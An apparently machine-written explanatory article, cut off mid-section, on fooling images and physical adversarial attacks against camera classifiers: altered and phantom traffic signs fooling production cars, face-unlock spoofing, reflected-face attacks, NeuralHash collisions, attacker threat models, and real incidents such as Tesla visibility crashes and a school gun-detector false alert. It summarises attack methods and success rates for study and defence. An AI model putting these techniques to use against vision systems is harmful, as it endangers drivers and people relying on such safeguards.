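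To create a false object, the pattern has to fool the detector in four frames in a row, but only once. Suppose it fools the detector in half of all frames, independently in each. The chance of fooling a given four frames in a row is about 6%, but over 40 frames, or two seconds at 20 frames per second, the chance of at least one such run is about 75%. A tracker with these settings would remove brief flickers but not a pattern that works half the time.

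### Tests on commercial cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, extended the *DARTS* method to a production car whose software they could not inspect. They altered speed-limit signs so that the changes looked like wear or sun damage. They first tested about 1,500 designs by photographing them on a television screen, then printed a small selection and drove past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h.

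About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and these worked on almost every lap. That figure includes some signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute. As with *DARTS*, the success rate applies only to shortlisted signs. These were also real signs that the car misread, so it correctly detected a speed sign.

A broader test gave much weaker results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published methods for hiding signs from cars, using four recent models from popular brands. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, three times each, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. The pattern worked every time in two combinations, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6%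 reported in the original papers for tests on unfamiliar systems.

The group found a feature that might explain the difference. They showed each car a real sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. A pattern that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment of the approach, whereas a pattern that creates a false sign may need to work only once. If the approach gives the car $m$ chances to memorise a sign, and the pattern succeeds at each with probability $x$, then

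$$P(\text{hide}) = x^m \qquad\qquad P(\text{create}) = 1 - (1 - x)^m$$

With a 50% success rate on each of five chances, hiding a sign works 3% of the time and creating one works 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a fuller version of these formulas to one published method, with patterns made for a different network from the one under attack. They calculated success rates of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for creating one.

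The road tests give only mixed support to this explanation. The one car without such a memory resisted all six patterns tried on it, and the car that two patterns fooled has one. The formulas also treat the share of frames fooled as the chance that a car memorises a false sign, but that chance could be much lower if a car needs an unbroken run of detections first. The group did not show false signs to the cars, so their figures for creating signs are calculations.

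Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested false signs on commercial cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model to make prints that look like advertising logos or graffiti but that sign-reading systems classify as a chosen traffic sign. The prints succeeded in 83.3% of physical tests on average, across different distances, angles and lighting. The success rate was 97% against the systems in two production cars, tested with two types of sign.

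An earlier generator-based method had succeeded only 15.3% of the time in their tests, and 68% of the people they asked recognised its pictures as traffic signs, so the software was hardly wrong to do the same. DiffSign adds steps to keep readable words and numbers out of the picture. Its prints are still not fooling images in the strict sense, because a person can recognise a logo or a piece of graffiti. But they do make the camera system report a sign where a driver sees none, which is what matters on a road.

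The rise from 6.7% for hiding signs to 97% for creating them is in the direction that the memory formulas predict. But the two studies also used different methods, so memory may account for only part of the gap. Another of Ma and colleagues' results fits the formulas less well. In a driving simulator, DiffSign caused unnecessary emergency stops every time, while the older methods of creating signs never did. The formulas predict that even a simple older method should succeed 98% of the time when its designer knows the network. The simulated car may have had no such memory, or may have needed a longer run of detections before it braked.

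A car could use maps and other sensors to reject some false signs. Sitawarin and colleagues note that radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and GPS might show that a sign doesn't fit its surroundings, although only a camera can read the sign. They left testing this idea for later work. Such checks may not protect many current cars. Wang and colleagues found that, for 12 of 13 leading brands in the United States that offer sign recognition, the websites and manuals mention only a camera. A map alone would also not be enough, because it may not include genuine temporary signs at roadworks.

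What a car does with a false sign also varies. In the 2024 tests, success or failure depended on whether the right sign appeared on the car's display, where a driver could overrule it. The emergency stops in the 2025 study were simulated. A visual trick has made a production car do something physical, but in a less dangerous function. Morgulis and colleagues describe how Tencent's Keen Security Lab set off a Tesla's automatic wipers by showing noise on an electronic display in front of the car. Detecting rain presumably does not require finding an object first, which would remove one of the main obstacles for a meaningless picture. Of these tests, the wiper test is the closest to a 2014 fooling image working through the camera of a production car.

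## Who would use a fooling image, and when would something simpler do?

A fooling image suits an attacker who can show a system any picture, wants it to report something that isn't there, and expects nobody to look at the picture. Few attackers meet all three conditions, and many of those who do could use a photograph or a projector instead.

### What the attacker may present

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) argued that most papers on defending classifiers lacked a realistic one. Those papers assumed an attacker who receives a random photograph and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues defined an adversarial example as any input designed to make a model err, so their analysis also covers fooling images. The table shows how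 they sorted attackers by their freedom to choose the input, and its last column applies their scheme to fooling images.

| Rule | What the attacker may present | Example | Does a fooling image fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given picture, altered so that nobody can tell | None they found compelling | No |
| Content-preserving change | A given picture or video, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter | No |
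| Non-suspicious input | Anything a person would take for a real input | Walking past guards and a face recognition camera | Only where an odd pattern looks normal |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, malware | No, since it shows nothing |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone | Yes |

Fooling images partly fit the "non-suspicious" row. Researchers had already made an audio equivalent, sounds that voice assistants took as commands but people could not understand. Gilmer and colleagues thought that a short burst of such noise would seem more suspicious to a listener in some settings than in others. Similarly, an abstract poster attracts no attention on a café wall but looks strange in front of a face scanner.

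Whether a fooling image is useful also depends on the attacker's goal. Pirates, spammers and malware authors want real content to pass unnoticed, so a fooling image doesn't help them.

### Phones, entrances and stop signs

A thief alone with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of it, so this case suits a fooling image best. But a printed photo of the owner often works. Speight, in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, reports that the British consumer group Which? fooled 133 of the 208 phones it had tested since October 2022 (64%) this way. The share was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports that a consumers' association used the same method to open 92 of the 133 phones it had tested since June 2023 (69%).

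A fooling image would be much harder to use. Face unlock compares the camera image with one stored face, so the pattern would have to match a particular person instead of a broad class such as "starfish". The evolutionary searches also needed the network's scores and thousands of queries per class. A phone shows only whether it has unlocked, and it normally requires a PIN after a few failures.

Many phones that resist a photo would probably resist a flat pattern too. Apple's Face ID, for example, projects thousands of dots to measure the depth of a face. Recent Google Pixel phones are a possible exception, because they rely on an ordinary camera and better software to resist photos. A pattern might in principle get past that software, but Which? tested only photographs.

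At the guarded entrance, a camera scans for people on a banned list while guards check that everyone's face is visible. An intruder needs a disguise that looks like an ordinary face, so a fooling image would fail at once. Gilmer and colleagues class the attack as unconstrained if there are no guards, but the intruder would still gain little from a fooling image, because he wants to avoid a match and could simply wear a mask.

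If a door opens only for listed people, an intruder has a reason to want a false match with one of them. Gilmer and colleagues expect such an attacker to prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which deceives the guards as well as the software. A guard might compare the visitor with the picture the system returns, and a fooling image would fail that comparison.

Their best-known example is the stop sign. Altering one subtly takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual software, whereas knocking it over takes none and works in any light and from any angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down. A subtle alteration might last for months, while people would probably notice a fallen sign and put it back. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can prolong an attack, but say attackers rarely depend on it.

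Knocking a sign over only hides it, though. The simple way to create a false sign is to display a picture of one. Shops already sell T-shirts with speed limit signs on them.

### The security camera of 2014

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* suggested that people near a security camera might not notice an intruder showing it a noise image instead of a face. That is plausible for bystanders, but a guard who expects to see a face will ask why a visitor is holding up a card. Holding any picture in front of a camera looks odd, so an abstract pattern is only a little less suspicious than a photograph.

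The pattern may have the advantage of being less incriminating, since a recording of someone in a patterned scarf is not clear evidence of impersonation, as a recording of someone wearing another person's face would be. But the attacker has to make a pattern that passes a face detector and matches an authorised person after the lens has blurred it. A good photograph of that person does both, unless the system checks for depth or signs of life.

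Several facts can reverse this comparison, the most important being that nobody looks at the input, either at the time or later. Gilmer and colleagues show why later review matters with the example of a number plate designed to make a traffic camera misread it. The wrongly ticketed driver would complain and a person would examine the photo, so an attacker does better with a spray or mud that makes the plate unreadable to people as well.

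Repeated use also favours the fooling image. Suppose a pattern takes $F$ hours to design and $f$ hours to use each time, a simpler method takes $s$ hours each time, and both work equally often. The pattern is cheaper overall once the number of uses $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{F}{s - f}$$

If designing the pattern takes 100 hours, using it takes 0.1 hours and the simpler method takes 1 hour, the pattern saves time overall after 111 uses. The same pattern has to keep working throughout, but a defender who collects copies of it can train the classifier to reject them. Some of Goodfellow's co-authors argued that a defence which raises a model's ordinary error rate should be assumed to make it less secure. Goodfellow disagreed, and thought that security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. Fooling images are repeatable and, with access to the classifier's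 scores, easy to find, but most of those from 2014 did not transfer to networks of another design.

Finally, the attacker may want a result that no real object would produce. Freiberger and colleagues' image for 25 ImageNet classes outscored nearly all real photographs of those classes, and no ordinary photograph could replace it. In other cases a suitable object exists but is illegal or dangerous to have, and a meaningless picture that gets the same label is less risky.

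### Deceiving cars with recognisable pictures

Attackers who want a car to detect something that isn't there can show it a picture of that thing. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, in *Phantom of the ADAS*, call such pictures phantoms. An image of a pedestrian projected onto the road made a Tesla brake. A stop sign that appeared for a fraction of a second in an advertisement on a digital billboard made the car stop in the middle of the road. A Mobileye 630, a device that warns drivers, gave false notifications. The researchers say the method takes a few hundred dollars of equipment and no special expertise.

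In these cases the classifier labels the picture correctly, but the object isn't really there, so a classifier immune to fooling images would still report a phantom. The researchers proposed a separate check that uses four small networks to assess an object's light, context, surface and depth. They suspect that Tesla's system acted on the camera alone, even though radar and ultrasonic sensors had detected nothing, because its designers preferred a needless stop to a collision. If so, those sensors would not have prevented the system from acting on a fooling image either.

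Printed pictures work too. Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022), in *bAdvertisement*, changed a 35 to a 30 in a lottery advertisement and fixed the advertisement to the back of a car in a closed car park. A Mobileye 630 PRO in the car behind reported a 30 km/h speed limit. It also reported a limit of 50 km/h, a number already in the original advertisement, so that error needed no alteration. The same device accepted signs in the wrong colours and signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. It notifies the driver but does not control the car.

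A more elaborate method from December 2025 uses pavement art. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, stretched pictures of vehicles so that they would look upright from an approaching car. For a camera at height $H$, a near edge at distance $d$ and an apparent object height $h$, similar triangles give the length of the picture on the road:

$$L = \frac{d\,h}{H - h}$$

In simulation, the method succeeded more than 90% of the time in good conditions. The detectors began to report a vehicle only within about 10 metres. At 30 to 40 mph, this left 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to react, which is too little for a safe manoeuvre but enough to trigger hard braking.

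The method seems harder to use than Shuvo and Hossain's description of it as simple and cheap, judging by their own formula. An illusion 1 metre high needs a picture 16 metres long if the camera is 1.5 metres up and the picture's near edge is 8 metres away. Under a companion formula, a picture 1.8 metres wide at the near edge would be 5.4 metres wide at the far edge, which is wider than a traffic lane. An illusion as high as the camera would need an infinitely long picture. A driver sitting near the camera would probably see the false car as well.

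A projector is easier to use than a fooling image. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026), projected lane lines pulled small research cars off course. Those cars drove at 1 to 2 metres per second with a single camera and no special defences, so the experiment is weak evidence about commercial cars.

### A reflected face

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, used a Victorian stage illusion against face recognition. They placed a sheet of glass at an angle between the camera and a face, so that it reflected a second face from a tablet. If $R$ is the share of light that the glass reflects, the camera records

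$$I_{\text{captured}} = (1 - R)\,I_{\text{face}} + R\,I_{\text{ghost}}$$

They estimated $R$ at about 9%, so the tablet had to be roughly ten times as bright as the face for the two to contribute equally.

The attack needs no access to the face recognition model, but it had only modest success at impersonation. Five open-source face matchers accepted the reflected person in 0% to 7.3% of frames with thresholds set to accept 1% of strangers, and in 0.5% to 9.3% with thresholds set to accept 5%. One matcher, ArcFace, accepted a false identity in about a third of frames at the 5% setting, but most of these matches were to someone whose face was not in the picture. Such a match would open a door that admits anyone on a long list, but would not unlock a particular person's phone.

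An intruder may need the matcher to accept only one frame, so the attack looks stronger when successes are counted by video. At the stricter setting, the matcher buffalo_l accepted the reflected person at least once in 27 of 100 videos.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka also report that the attack evaded software meant to detect spoofing. With the attack at full strength, the three detectors they tested passed between 80% and 95% of frames. But the "live" faces in the experiment were pictures on a laptop, and the detectors passed 90% to 95% of those even when there was no reflection. Holding up a screen is a common way to cheat face recognition, and detectors that fail to catch it might also have accepted a plain picture of the target on the laptop.

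### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

They also obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing sites, fake pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The group examined a small subset of the rest and found simple tricks that had been in use for decades.

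The study examined only samples that made the detector uncertain, so it would have missed a successful fooling image, which makes a model confident. It is therefore better evidence that simple methods work than that nobody uses advanced ones. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers may use gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

Their analysis of a 2021 contest supports the argument about cost. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on optimisation. Counting queries, as most research does, therefore misses the attacker's working time. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only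 three gave a cost in dollars.

Other reviews agree. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposed real-world cases, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. The problems it identifies include attacks that would not achieve a real attacker's goal and academic demonstrations with no clear malicious user. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated the view that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, though it concerns network intrusion, not cameras. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, 2020) likewise said that nobody had yet encountered attacks of this kind on cars in the wild, and attributed this to the risk of exposure, since an attacker had to go to the scene.

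Incident records would miss some successful attacks. If a fooling image opened an unattended door, the log might show only an authorised entry. Even so, attackers have been able to make fooling images since 2014, and the known cases involve simpler methods.

### Systems that accept uploaded files

Uploading a file avoids the loss of image quality from printing and filming, and the attacker doesn't have to appear in person. Attackers already make pictures from scratch for systems that accept uploads. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an example of image spam, an advertisement drawn to get past an email filter. Image spam has to carry a readable message, however. An unreadable picture is more useful for attracting a false label, as in the 2014 suggestion about search rankings.

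The attacker's access to the model matters more here than the camera does. If an app contains a copy of the classifier, an attacker can test millions of pictures in private. If the classifier runs only on the company's servers, the company can see each test, and a social media site might ban the account after the first prohibited upload.

Apple's NeuralHash shows how quickly people can exploit a copy. It is a matching system, not a classifier. It reduces a picture to a short fingerprint, and Apple proposed comparing the fingerprints of users' pictures with those of known child abuse images. Two different pictures $x$ and $t$ collide if they have the same fingerprint, $h(x) = h(t)$. A deliberate collision resembles a fooling image because an innocent picture produces a false match, but the picture is made to match one stored fingerprint rather than the general features of a class.

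A version of NeuralHash was already on iPhones in 2021, and outsiders took barely two weeks to reverse engineer it. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a report on the risks of scanning users' devices, within 48 hours of the code's publication anonymous people had made several pictures that matched a chosen target. They also released a toolkit for making more. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) showed that visually minor changes to an image could force a collision.

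Collisions also occur by accident. *Bugs in our Pockets* shows two from the full ImageNet collection of 14 million pictures. Those pictures form about 100 trillion pairs, so accidental collisions seem to be very rare, but their rarity did not stop people from making collisions deliberately.

The simpler method is worse here, because someone who wanted to flood the system with false alarms would have to use real abuse images, which are a serious crime to possess. A collision triggers the system with a harmless file that other people might download without suspicion. After researchers published their attacks, Apple said it intended to add further fingerprint checks on its servers. A forged picture would then also have to match under a function that the attacker could not inspect.

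## What has gone wrong in camera systems in use?

The most serious well-documented failures happened when the cameras' view was poor. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating nine Tesla crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as glare, fog and dust. It has recorded two more crashes in which snow covered a Tesla's cameras. The clearest natural error is a single alert from a school's gun detector about a student with a crisp packet. None of these incidents is a confirmed use of a fooling image.

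| Type of input | Documented cases | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative or badly degraded frames | 11 crashes, 9 of them still under investigation | One death |
| Natural errors | 1 false gun alert | Police handcuffed a student at gunpoint |
| Deliberate deception | Reports of drivers showing doll heads to a cabin camera; no fooling images | No harm established |
| Cause not established | About 25,900 incidents of unexpected braking; two crashes involving stationary cars | Deaths in both crashes |

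### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. It relies only on cameras, as Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021. The company then added a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after carmakers' mandatory crash reports showed four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD on. One crash killed a pedestrian and another caused an injury (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024).

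By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no warning until immediately before impact. NHTSA found further crashes of this sort in Tesla's answers to its questions, and in those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

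These cars failed to report vehicles that were there and failed to report that their cameras were impaired, whereas a classifier that labels a fooling image reports something that isn't there. NHTSA's documents are evidence that a camera system can carry on as normal when its pictures have become unreliable, which is the practical worry about uninformative frames. But they contain no softmax scores and no statement that the software gave anything a confident label, so they are not evidence that a classifier was nearly certain about an empty picture.

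It is also unclear whether the frames were empty, because NHTSA has not published the video and glare or dust may have hidden only part of the scene. In some of the nine crashes, a person looking at the same picture might still have made out the vehicle, which would put those crashes near the boundary with natural errors.

Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it sent NHTSA its report of the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

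Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed a way of counting photons directly that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. That might help when the sun is low, but it would not let a camera see through thick dust or fog.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes as the agency's last investigative step. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, which is the number equipped with FSD, not the number known to have failed. NHTSA said that its concerns applied to both the original system and the updated version, and that it would examine six more recent incidents. It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

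### What the regulator asked Tesla in July 2026

In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, the agency made 24 requests. Several treat the degradation detector as a classifier in its own right, one that sorts camera views into "good enough" and "too poor". NHTSA asked for the detector's cut-off point, the number of training examples with fog, glare or airborne dust, and its counts of correct and incorrect decisions. Those counts would give two error rates:

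$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP + FN} \qquad\qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of poor views the detector flagged, and $FN$ is the number it missed. $FP$ is the number of good views it flagged, and $TN$ is the number it did not flag.

A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but lets more poor views through. NHTSA also asked for details of every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and of any resulting rise in missed detections.

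In the letter, NHTSA asked what confidence value triggers the warning to the driver. That value measures the software's confidence that visibility is poor, not an image classifier's confidence that it has detected a pedestrian or a car.

Other requests concern the driver, who is the last safeguard once the software has missed the problem. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. The agency asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also asked whether public statements were accurate, including a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed either post would have less reason to take over in fog.

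NHTSA also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The document's contents are not public, so despite its title it is not yet evidence that radar would have prevented these crashes.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records an extension to 23 September for eight of them, including the details of each crash and the changes intended to reduce needless braking. The extension did not cover the detector's counts of hits and misses. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash in mid-October, still treated the investigation as open, and no recall or closure had been reported by 5 December 2026.

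### Snow on the lens

The camera frames in two minor crashes fit the definition of "uninformative" better than those in the nine serious ones. Both crashes involved Actually Smart Summon, a Tesla function that drives the car a short distance across a car park while its owner supervises from a phone. In each case, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras, the software did not detect this, and the car hit an unoccupied parked vehicle. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) reports that the obstruction was visible in the camera picture on the phone, but neither user stopped the car.

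These users had the blocked picture in front of them, and one would expect a person to recognise it at once, but that was evidently not enough. They may have been watching the car or assumed that the software would stop by itself, and NHTSA does not say which.

Tesla released updates in January 2025 to detect blocked cameras, including changes to help the software miss fewer blockages by snow or condensation. This is the simplest repair in these records, perhaps because a layer of snow is easier to recognise than gradually worsening glare.

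The two snow crashes were among 97 that NHTSA counted for this function, none of which injured anyone. The others mostly involved parking gates, neighbouring cars and short bollards. NHTSA attributes almost all of them to the software or the user failing to detect or respond to the surroundings, but does not separate the software's failures from the user's. In some, the system probably missed an object in a clear picture, which is a different error from giving the object the wrong label.

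### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert, a commercial system that searches pictures from the county's school cameras for guns, raised an alert about him. Police arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that the police found only an empty crisp packet.

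People had caught the mistake 17 minutes before the first police car arrived. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) puts the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 two school safety officials and a colleague from the police had looked at it and cancelled it. At 7:17 the school's principal, who didn't know this, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. That officer called the local station because it was after school hours, and the first car arrived at 7:23.

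Maryland's inspector general for education investigated how the principal had missed the message. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal had opened the video from a text message and paused it to enlarge the picture. Investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the note that reviewers had cancelled the alert. The principal noticed it only after the police had finished at the school.

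The first human check had also failed. In an earlier report by The Baltimore Banner, an Omnilert spokesman said the company's own monitoring team had examined the picture and passed it to the school system because it closely resembled someone holding a gun. The harm therefore happened only because the software and the company's staff made the same mistake and the next reviewers' correct decision then went unread.

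Outsiders can't easily judge how bad the software's error was, because Omnilert has not released the picture. The spokesman said that it still looks like a gun to most people, even when they know it isn't one. The police showed the picture to Allen, who said that it looked like a bag of crisps. The district's reviewers decided within two minutes that there was no weapon, which supports calling the software's mistake a natural error. The company's reaction suggests that the mistake was less glaring than labelling a lynx a park bench.

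The accounts also differ on what set off the alert. Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way Allen held it. The inspector general concluded that the software had responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip, and not to the packet. If so, the error resembles the many on ImageNet-A that came from an object's surroundings. None of the accounts gives the software's confidence score. It was high enough to raise an alert, but it may not have been close to certainty.

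Allen's family suspected racial bias. The inspector general, who had received similar complaints, found none, but Allen's grandfather still believes that bias played a part.

A system of this size can be expected to raise false alerts. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras. Suppose the software checked one picture per second from each camera for eight hours a day, and wrongly flagged one picture in 100 million. It would check about 274 million pictures a day and raise nearly three false alerts, or about 500 in a school year of 180 days. These rates are invented, but the size of the result is plausible. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police.

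Because so few alerts need a response, safety depends mostly on how people handle the rest. The company and the district both said the system worked as intended, since its task is to refer possible threats to people. That describes the software fairly, but the intended process also relies on a cancellation stopping further action. It did not, because other staff received the alerts "for awareness" and could act on them. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the inspector general's warning that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

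Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Its head of school safety told the Banner that the county had seen no false positives. He also described contacting parents when the software had flagged children playing with toy weapons, so he may not count an alert as false if the picture shows something like a gun. Even so, sending alerts to fewer people would have prevented the Kenwood search without any change to the software.

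### Braking for nothing

Needless braking by Teslas has affected far more people but done much less harm. NHTSA began investigating in February 2022, after owners complained that cars using cruise control or other driver assistance had slowed suddenly on open roads. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, reports about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars. The agency identified no collisions or injuries.

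Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, until the driver pressed the accelerator. A simple calculation shows why this seldom leads to a crash. If a car loses speed $\Delta v$ evenly over a time $T$, and the driver behind does not react at all, the gap between them shrinks by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta v\,T$$

At the top of both ranges, a car that slows steadily by 20 mph over three seconds ends up about 13 metres closer to a car behind that holds its speed. At 65 mph, a two-second gap is about 58 metres, but a half-second gap is only about 15 metres. The absence of collisions is therefore also partly due to drivers keeping their distance and reacting.

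Many drivers said that the braking happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data were consistent with the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, but it did not establish what the software had detected in any incident. The camera system may have misclassified shadows as obstacles. If so, these were thousands of natural errors. But a car can also brake needlessly because of a wrong speed limit or a poor prediction of what another vehicle will do.

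Reports became rare after Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022. There were 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because the hazard was low, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

### Deliberate deception

The closest thing to an attack in these records is drivers deceiving their own cars. Tesla uses a camera inside the car to check that the driver is watching the road, and Digital Trends mentions reports of owners fooling it with plastic doll heads. This is deliberate, but a doll's head is not a fooling image, because people can recognise it as an imitation of a face. Some drivers may be able to avoid the monitoring without a doll, since Tesla's manual says it does not activate when something covers the lens or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes.

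Apruzzese and colleagues' search for real incidents caused by adversarial examples also found none, but it is three years old.

### What incident records miss

The record of uninformative frames is probably incomplete, even for cars in the United States, where carmakers must report certain crashes involving driver assistance. NHTSA said in March 2026 that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes, and that this could have led to under-reporting.

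Late reports are another problem. The rules then in force required Tesla to report most such crashes within one or five days of learning of them. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) opened an audit because many reports described crashes from several months earlier or more. It lists about 120 such reports, including one for a crash among the four with which the visibility investigation began. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The audit was also meant to establish whether any reports were still missing. In October 2025 NHTSA followed up with a formal letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

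Complaints from owners are a poor substitute, because they favour errors that drivers notice. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints about needless braking, but its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists none for the visibility investigation. A driver notices when a car brakes on an empty road. If the software fails to detect that glare has obscured the camera's view, and nothing is in the way, the driver has nothing to complain about. Publicity also affects the numbers, as NHTSA observed that complaints about braking rose around news reports and official announcements.

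The Kenwood case became public because of what happened after the mistake. If the principal had read the cancellation, the alert would have been one among thousands, and no outsider would have known of it. There must be many natural errors in such systems that reviewers dismiss in a minute or two, so one documented case is almost no evidence of how often they occur.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the reports, so nobody outside the company and the regulator can tell whether the cars stopped because of a false object, a blocked camera or something unrelated to vision. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of a Californian motorway and seriously injured two officers in a parked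 patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part.

An attack could be hidden among such cases. If someone put up a printed pattern that made passing cars brake, each driver would probably report an unexplained slowdown, and the complaint form would not show the pattern. The 25,900 braking incidents do not look like attacks, since many drivers described the same sunlight and shadows and the reports became less frequent after software updates. But this evidence does not rule out a few deliberate cases.

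The most important missing number is how often cameras deliver blank, blocked or corrupted frames in the first place. Ceccarelli and Secci described the ways in which a vehicle camera can fail, but a list of faults is not a frequency, and the NHTSA documents count crashes, not frames. The expected number of crashes is a product of several unknowns:

$$\text{crashes} = N \times p_{\text{impaired}} \times p_{\text{unnoticed}} \times p_{\text{crash}}$$

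$N$ is the number of journeys, $p_{\text{impaired}}$ is the share of journeys on which something impairs the cameras, $p_{\text{unnoticed}}$ is the share of those journeys on which the software fails to detect the impairment in time, and $p_{\text{crash}}$ is the chance that a crash follows.

The same nine crashes are consistent with very different detection rates. If cameras were impaired on a million journeys and the software missed the problem on 10% of them, there were 9 crashes per 100,000 missed cases. The detector would then work fairly well, and drivers would nearly always cope when it failed. If cameras were impaired on only 10,000 journeys and the software missed the problem on 90% of them, there was one crash per 1,000 missed cases, and the detector would be close to useless. The counts of hits and misses that NHTSA requested in July would help to distinguish these possibilities,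 provided that Tesla's test pictures resemble the conditions its cars meet on the road.

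## Do checks that reject meaningless images also catch natural errors?

Checks that reject meaningless images catch few natural errors. One of the best detectors rejected every blank and noisy image in a large test but accepted nearly all photographs of a seal the classifier had not been trained to recognise. The scores that best identify unfamiliar images are also often worse than ordinary softmax confidence at detecting wrong answers on familiar ones.

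The word "check" covers three different tasks here:

- Rejecting junk: refusing static, blank frames and fooling images, for which no label is right.
- Rejecting unknown objects: refusing a clear photograph of something outside the classifier's classes, such as the *Tyrannosaurus rex* in ImageNet-O.
- Flagging wrong answers: doubting a label such as "cliff" for an alligator, when the right label was available.

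### How an OOD detector works

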